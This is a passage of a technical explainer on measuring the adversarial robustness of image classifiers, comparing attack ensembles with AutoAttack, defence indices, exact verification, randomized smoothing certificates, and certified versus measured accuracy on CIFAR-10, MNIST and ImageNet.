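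*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) had already compared 576 attacks against a similar baseline, built from the best results of all the attacks. In that comparison, an attack's performance depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and the network's robustness, which is a good reason to average the index over many networks.

For the defence index, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any classifier in the pool achieves on each image, as in the table's last row. They call the resulting curve the defence frontier. Then

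defence index = area for this classifier ÷ area for the defence frontier

The frontier's area is 22 ÷ 5 = 4.4, so P scores 3.4 ÷ 4.4 = 77%. Q's distances also add up to 17, so it scores 77% too, although the two curves are very different. At ε = 2.5, Q has 100% accuracy and P has 60%, but at ε = 5, Q has 0% and P has 40%.

The score also depends on which other classifiers are in the pool. Adding a poor classifier, R, with distances of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 11 raises the frontier's area to 5.4 and lowers the scores of both P and Q from 77% to 63%. It can't change how P and Q rank against each other, because every classifier's area is divided by the same number. Within one dataset and norm, the defence index therefore gives the same ranking as average distance.

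### The comparison with AutoAttack

The table compares the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The middle columns show the number of networks on which each attack left lower accuracy than the other at the standard budget.

| Norm | Ensemble lower | Equal | AutoAttack lower | Average difference in accuracy | AutoAttack's queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 points, ensemble stronger | 372 to 7,006 |
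| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 points, ensemble stronger | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.2 points, AutoAttack stronger | 192 to 6,691 |

The ensemble's advantage in ℓ2 comes mostly from the ImageNet networks. On I3, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble left 15.5%. The differences on I9 and I10 were about four points. On the eight CIFAR-10 networks, the difference averaged only 0.7 points. Even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ2.

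In ℓ∞, the norm that most leaderboard entries use, the ensemble beat AutoAttack on only one network, by 0.2 points, and tied it on four, including one at 0% accuracy. The ensemble also needed more computation, since its 12,000 queries were at least 1.8 times what AutoAttack used on any held-out network in this norm. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a test at 8/255 alone.

AutoAttack needs a separate run for each ε on the curve. On C6 in ℓ∞, one run at 8/255 took 6,558 queries per image, so two such runs would use more queries than the 12,000-query ensemble needs for the whole curve. By the attack index, this ensemble was at least as good as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

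That comparison somewhat favours the ensemble. AutoAttack's curve is only an estimate between its ten budgets, and the researchers chose the ensembles to maximize the same index on the training networks. The combined curve used as the reference also comes from the ensemble's own pool, so an adversarial example that only AutoAttack found doesn't lower that curve, and the ensemble isn't penalized for missing it. The accuracies at the standard budgets don't have these problems. Someone who wants the lowest curve could run both and keep the smallest distance for each image.

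### How much the order changes with epsilon

Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by AutoAttack accuracy at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places across those values. All ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under ℓ∞ attacks. They conclude that rankings at a single ε are highly unstable.

These published counts don't separate large reversals in rank from moves that mean very little. At the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the networks ranked 8th to 13th have accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of about three points can move a network five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the top three are within 0.9 points of each other, or nine images. Where ε is large enough that most networks have close to zero accuracy, the order can depend on one or two images.

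The defence index ranking can also be checked against the ranking at the standard ε, with both computed from the 12,000-query ensemble. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, only C8, which rises from 14th to 3rd, and C9, which rises from 15th to 7th, differ by five places or more. In ℓ∞, no CIFAR-10 network moves more than two places, and on ImageNet only I3 moves more than one, from first to fourth. This does not contradict the larger counts, because networks can move up and down the ranking along the curve and end up near where they started. The small differences suggest that the choice between a standard ε and a whole-curve index matters little for most of these networks.

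The exceptions are substantial. At the standard ℓ2 budget, C4 is more accurate than C8 (70.1% against 62.2%), but C8 has the higher defence index (73.9 against 58.3), so its average distance is 27% greater. On ImageNet, I3's accuracy is almost nine percentage points higher than I1's at 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at a larger budget and their indices are nearly equal, at 75.0 and 74.1.

Two networks can also have nearly the same accuracy at the standard ε but differ in robustness at other values. C1 and C18 have 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy at 8/255, but C1's index is 69.3 and C18's is 62.5. C1 comes from a 2022 paper on adversarial training for large perturbations, so one would expect it to have an advantage at large budgets.

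Which CIFAR-10 network ranks first in ℓ∞ depends on the measure. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, C4 has 67.8% accuracy and C6 has 66.5%, and the ensemble gives C4 almost the same lead. On the defence index, C6 leads by 87.7 to 83.8. C6's curve must therefore be above C4's at some budgets, most likely beyond 8/255, since two thirds of the images have distances larger than that.

Scionis and colleagues say I1 and I3 are the only ℓ∞ pair whose curves they saw cross beyond the standard budget, which seems inconsistent with their own figures for C4 and C6. The lead at 8/255 is also uncertain, because 1.3 points is only 13 images. If the two networks' results differ on 10% of the images, the margin of sampling error on the difference is about ±2 points.

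### Ranks across norms

The choice of norm affects the ranking much more than using a whole curve instead of a single ε does. The table gives the defence-index ranks, out of 20, of six CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Training norm | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
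| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C10 and C11 have the same design and come from the same paper, so the training norm is probably the main reason for their different ranks. Training on ℓ2 changes gave C11 good results in three norms, while C10 did best in the norm it had trained on. C9 trained on three norms together but ranks only 15th in ℓ∞. No network is the most robust of the 20 overall, and an average of the four ranks would depend on the weight given to each norm.

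The ImageNet ranks vary less across norms, with I4, I9 and I10 among the top four in every norm. But all ten ImageNet networks were trained on ℓ∞ changes, so comparing them can't show how the training norm affects the order.

### Rejecting a candidate early

Extra queries can only lower a measured curve or leave it unchanged, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Suppose a developer has tested an established network A with 12,000 queries and wants to compare it with a candidate B. The developer first tests B with 4,000. If B's curve is already below A's at every ε, the developer can reject B without running the other 8,000 queries, because they could not raise its curve.

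In their example, A is C6 and B is C9, both in ℓ∞. At 8/255, C9 has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries and C6 has 66.7% after 12,000. The researchers conclude that C9 is less robust at every ε, but the rule shows only that more queries on C9 can't reverse the order. C6's curve is also an upper limit, which a stronger attack could lower. For C9 to be more robust at 8/255, C6's measured accuracy would have to be more than 30 points too high. That is very unlikely, since AutoAttack and the ensemble agree on C6 to within 0.2 points, but this is a judgement about C6 and doesn't follow from the rule.

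If B's curve is above A's after 4,000 queries, the developer has learned much less, because the remaining queries or a different attack might lower B's curve. B now appears to be ahead, so B's attack gap is the one to limit.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* that an attack with too few steps can greatly overstate a network's robustness. They added a simple classifier to each of 42 pretrained networks and attacked them in ℓ2 at ε = 0.25. Under 10 steps of PGD, ViT-B/16 kept the correct label on 60.1% of the images it had initially classified correctly, but under 200 steps it did so on only 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16 lost just two percentage points between the two attacks. Across all 42 networks, accuracy under the 10-step attack had almost no correlation (−0.006) with how far it fell under the 200-step attack.

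The long attack took 41 hours of graphics-processor time for the whole set, and the short one about two. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the short attack's own results, and found one they call drift:

drift = (fall in the lead under PGD − fall under a single step) ÷ fall predicted by the gradient

For example, on the earlier one-dimensional image, where FGSM overshot, the gradient predicted a fall of 5.33 at ε = 8. The single step produced no fall and the best change within ε produced a fall of 1.33, so the drift is 0.25. A high value means that the first gradient poorly indicated the best direction and that an iterative attack achieved a larger fall by departing from it.

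A network's median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later fall in accuracy. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing by accuracy would find five, about as many as choosing at random. Drift is useful for deciding which networks to test harder, but low drift doesn't confirm that a network's lead is real, because both attacks used to measure drift may have failed.

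The 4,000-query ensembles are much stronger than 10 steps of PGD. Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 never lowered accuracy by more than 3.2 points on the 30 public networks at the standard budgets. However, most of those networks came from RobustBench, which excludes several kinds of model that tend to defeat gradient attacks, so they are not a random selection.

### An index or a fixed epsilon

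The defence index gives equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance in the pool, which is still a choice about ε. Other indices weight the curve differently. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) argue that a classifier too inaccurate to use deserves no credit, so they count area only while accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. They compare their index with two earlier ones, ARA and ROBY. ARA counts the area above random guessing. ROBY divides the range of ε over which accuracy exceeds a threshold by the largest plausible ε.

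The comparison between classifiers P and Q from the invented example depends heavily on the index. The table assumes ten classes, a threshold of 50% and a largest plausible ε of 8.

| Index | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Area above random guessing (ARA) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Area while accuracy is above 50% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Range above 50% ÷ largest plausible ε (ROBY) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

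Whether Q ties with P or finishes well ahead depends as much on the threshold as on the formula. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default threshold of 25% for ten classes, at which P and Q tie again at 3.4. In their own tests on CIFAR networks, they set it at 70%, and a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 beat networks trained at larger budgets, whose gains were mostly at accuracies below the threshold.

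A score at a fixed ε is easy to interpret. If an attacker can't change any pixel by more than 8/255, C4's 67.8% is the relevant score and C6's larger area doesn't matter. The area under the curve is more useful when nobody knows the attacker's limit, but it can include budgets so large that the original label is no longer correct. Measuring the area only up to the largest ε at which people can still name the object would avoid this, though someone would have to choose that limit. The curve itself should appear beside the score.

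Area also gives the most weight to images with large distances, which can come from a failed attack as easily as from a robust network. The 2026 study's pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fairly test defences that mask their gradients. Gradient attacks greatly overstated the ℓ2 distances of the PGD-trained MNIST network, so a gradient-only index would have ranked it far too high. Its inflated distances would also have raised the defence frontier and lowered every other network's score. Black-box attacks could be added to the pool without changing the indices, which need only a distance for each image, but the researchers would need a common way to measure how much computation each attack uses.

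## Networks whose true curve can be computed or bounded by proof

Attacks limit the true curve only from above, but a proof can limit it from below. Certified accuracy, C(ε), is the share of images for which someone has proved that no change within ε causes an error. On the same images,

C(ε) ≤ T(ε) ≤ M(ε)

### Comparing two intervals

Each classifier's true accuracy lies somewhere between its certified and measured values, so A's true lead over B has limits too:

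C_A − M_B ≤ T_A − T_B ≤ M_A − C_B

A certificate shows that the gap of the apparent winner, A, cannot exceed M_A − C_A, which is the limit needed to apply the attack-gap identity. In these invented cases, both classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 images at the same ε. The figures are percentages.

| | A certified | A measured | B certified | B measured | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
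| First case | 48 | 55 | 30 | 44 | 4 to 25 points |
| Second case | 40 | 55 | 30 | 44 | −4 to 25 points |

In the first case, A is more robust on these images whatever attack comes later, because new attacks can only lower B's 44% and can't bring A below its certified 48%. In the second case, A's measured lead is the same 11 points, but the intervals overlap. The true accuracies for A and B could be 54% and 31%, or 41% and 43%, so we can't tell which network is more robust. The lower limit on A's lead doesn't use B's certified accuracy, so only A needs a proof. KW's lead over AT at 2/255 was a real example of the first case.

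### Finding the true smallest change

For a very small network, a program can find d(x) itself. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a fully connected MNIST network with 24 units per layer, about 20,000 weights and 97% clean accuracy. Their verifier, Reluplex, works on ReLU networks, which are linear once the tester knows which units output zero and which pass their input through unchanged.

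The tester writes the network and the limit on the change as linear equations and ReLU constraints. Reluplex then either proves that no image within that limit gets the target label or returns one that does. A binary search over the limit starts from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and narrows the range to 0.001. A binary search that used an attack instead of Reluplex could not rule out images the attack had missed. The method also handles the ℓ1 norm, because |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, but it then needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

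For each of ten digits, the researchers ran a search for every one of the nine wrong labels, on both an ordinary network and one trained with PGD. Many searches ran out of time, so the table gives average ℓ∞ distances only for those that finished.

| Network | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD-trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

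The attack came within about 12% of the true minimum distance on average, but in many instances the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Taking random steps before the attack didn't help much, but taking a small step towards the known nearest example did, so random restarts probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

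On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although the distance fell in seven of them. No future attack can change these distances. The factor probably overstates the benefit of the training, because the searches that finished on the ordinary network were those with short distances. Over all 90 searches, the distances found by the attack rose by a factor of 3.5.

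### A network as an integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified much larger networks. Suppose a ReLU computes y = max(x, 0) and its input x must lie between l and u. They replace it with four inequalities and a switch a, which is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ x − l × (1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which commercial solvers exist. The solver searches for an image within ε of the original on which a wrong label has the highest logit.

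With n switches there may be 2ⁿ combinations to try, so the method depends on removing switches. If l and u are both positive or both negative, the unit's state is already known and it needs no switch. In one convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method (KW), an average of 121 of the 4,804 units needed a switch per image at ε = 0.1. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image, or about 10 hours for the whole test set on eight processors. A network of the same design trained on PGD examples needed 546 switches and 136 seconds per image, and some images were still undecided after the 20-minute limit. The largest network, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 units and reached the limit on 0.31% of images, though its clean accuracy was only 27%.

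For five MNIST networks, the solver determined whether an attack could succeed on each test image, which gave the exact accuracy under attack. The table converts the published errors to accuracy in percent. Each row is a different network, so the rows don't form a curve.

| Training | ε | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KW | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.27 |
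| KW | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| KW | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
| KW | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |

Among images that the network classified correctly but that had an adversarial example within ε, PGD missed 11% on the first network and 43% on the fourth. Most of the images it missed had a true distance close to ε, probably because few starting points lead to an error in such cases. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside ε, which would make it look robust under PGD.

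### Whether the small gaps carry over

A 12% error in distance can cause a small or very large error in accuracy, depending on how steep the curve is. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost 38 points of accuracy between ε = 0.30 and 0.34. If an attack overstated every distance by 12% on a curve that steep, the measured accuracy could be more than 30 points too high.

The exactly verified networks are also a favourable sample for gradient attacks. When few units can change state, a network is easy to verify and nearly linear around each image, and gradient attacks work well on nearly linear functions. Another of Tjeng and colleagues' networks had only 500 units, but the bounds on its true accuracy were much further apart. Its accuracy was 88.5% under PGD. The solver found adversarial examples that reduced this to 85.6%, and it proved 69.2% of images robust. PGD therefore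 overestimated the true accuracy by at least 2.9 points and possibly by as much as 19.3.

None of these networks came from a defence known for gradient masking, so their small gaps are no reason to doubt large ones like PixelDefend's 65 points. A verifier works from the weights and doesn't need a useful gradient, so it could expose masking in a small network. Carlini and colleagues suggest using verifiers to test defences on small datasets, where verification is feasible, because they expect a defence that fails on a large dataset to fail on a small one too. Success on a small network is still weaker evidence than a proof for the large one, and a defence that relies on a large diffusion model has no small version to verify.

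Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that allows for rounding. On a small CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, this certifier lowered certified accuracy from 36.0% to 27.5% at best.

### A vote under noise

Exact verification doesn't scale to ordinary ImageNet networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead prove robustness for a smoothed classifier built from a base classifier. The base classifier labels many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size.

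Suppose the top label wins with probability p_A and no other label has a probability above p_B. The vote then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Cohen and colleagues use a simpler version that sets p_B to 1 − p_A:

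R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This gives 0.64 for the same image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simpler version certifies no radius when p_A is 0.5 or less. If the top label has 45% of the vote and the next has 20%, the full formula still certifies a radius of 0.18.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length s reduces the top label's share to

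Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s ÷ σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the vote, and a change of 0.64 may leave only half. No one can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, since the flat classifier really does fail there. Real networks have other boundaries, and their true distances may be much larger.

Since p_A is unknown, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to choose the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a comparison based on such certificates holds with high probability but not certainty. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

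Any certificate covers changes to the image the classifier receives. *Position* (2025) warns that an image someone has already altered can also get a certificate, which then applies to the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it uses unaltered test images with known labels.

### Where the certified curve stops

Each correctly labelled image gets a certified radius, and sorting these radii gives a curve of certified accuracy against ε. On 500 ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These are the best results over several noise levels, so no single classifier achieved all four. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this trade-off by replacing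 the single noise level.

For a single σ, the curve falls gradually and then drops straight to zero. The drop comes from the number of noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit for p_A is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the limit is 0.99993, so the largest possible radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

The curve must therefore stop at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1.0. The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the limit of 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.0. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ and would take ten times as much computation.

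The drop comes from a limit of the proof. If the base classifier gave every possible image the same label, no change of any size could alter the vote, yet the certificates would still end at 3.8σ. The images that lose their certificates there are those whose 100,000 copies all received the same label, so they are probably among the most robust. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, by contrast, attacks found real errors where the measured curve collapsed. Beyond 3.8σ, where certified accuracy is zero, the true accuracy is known only to lie between zero and the measured value.

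### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize the curve by the average certified radius (ACR), which assigns misclassified images a radius of zero. ACR equals the area under the certified curve, just as average distance equals the area under a measured curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR.

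Their example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier gives every image the same label, so it is wrong on half the images before any attack. The other correctly labels 90% of each image's noisy copies.

| Noisy copies | ACR, same answer always | ACR, 90% of copies correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The two classifiers swap places twice, and the useless one stays ahead with more than 200 copies. Its ACR can grow without limit with more copies, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

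A network can raise its ACR by being extremely confident on easy images. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard images than plain training on noisy images, and had lower clean accuracy. They then raised ACR directly, partly by discarding hard images during training, and achieved the highest ACR reported for CIFAR-10. Of ten earlier papers that customized a network and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on ACR alone.

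They recommend publishing the distribution of p_A across images instead. This seems right, because anyone can convert that distribution into a certified curve for any number of copies. The curve also shows the trade-off between lower accuracy at small radii and higher accuracy at large ones, which ACR doesn't show.

### The best certified and measured accuracies

The best measured accuracy and the best certified accuracy usually come from different networks. The highest true accuracy of any existing network still lies between the two, if both accuracies are for the same images, norm and ε.

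On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ at 8/255, the best measured accuracy is about 73.6%. This is the 74.1% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network minus half a point, because the smaller test in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives results about that much higher than the leaderboard's. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists certified accuracies of up to 35.3%, about 38 points lower. The true gap is somewhat narrower, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget.

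A Lipschitz certificate limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class network's score can change by at most 1 for each unit of ℓ2 change in the image, and zero separates the classes, a score of 0.3 guarantees the label within a radius of 0.3. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, but it can be far too loose. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps it tight by using layers that preserve distances, and scales such networks to two billion parameters. These certificates hold with certainty and don't require noisy copies of the image.

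On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, they certify 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Accuracy under attack is usually measured at a slightly larger epsilon, 0.5, where the leading network of 2021 kept 82.3%. Its measured accuracy can't be lower at 0.42, so the interval between certified and measured accuracy there is at least 26 points wide if 55.8% is the certified end. Smoothing may narrow it. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports certified accuracy up to 6.4 points higher than earlier diffusion-based smoothing at 0.5, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains of 2.7 points at 0.75 and 3.8 at 1.0.

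For ImageNet in ℓ∞ at 4/255, *VanillaBench* lists a network with 62.1% measured accuracy. Certified training in this norm uses shrunken images and a budget of 1/255, so there is no comparable proof, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 62%. Certificates in ℓ2 don't narrow this range, because changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1, and smoothing with σ = 1.0 can certify only up to 3.8.

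For ImageNet in ℓ2, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% accuracy at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0. The smoothed classifier of 2019 had already reached 37% at 1.0, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong and it was tested on only 500 images. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), smoothing with diffusion models still certifies higher accuracy than the paper's new method, but takes 9 to 12 times as long to run. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at 1.5. It also reports 5.42% at 2.0 with σ = 0.25, which is a radius of 8σ. The standard smoothing proof cannot certify a radius that large with any practical number of noisy copies, so these results need either a different proof or a correction. RobustBench has no ℓ2 track for ImageNet, so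 there is no standard measured accuracy to compare with these figures.

The interval between certified and measured accuracy can be very narrow for a single network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified and AutoAttack accuracy for its networks, as does the 2025 comparison that gave the 35.3% figure. One network in that comparison has 35.3% certified and 35.4% measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so its true accuracy is known to within 0.1 points, but its clean accuracy is only 48.9%.

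Even so, this network is provably more robust than some defences that were once reported to have far higher accuracy under attack. AutoAttack with extra restarts cut the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 7.4% at almost the same budget. If both results cover the full CIFAR-10 test set, the certified network, at 35.3%, leads by at least 27.9 points. Feature Scatter's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.64%, which is above 35.3%, so we don't know which of those two is more robust.
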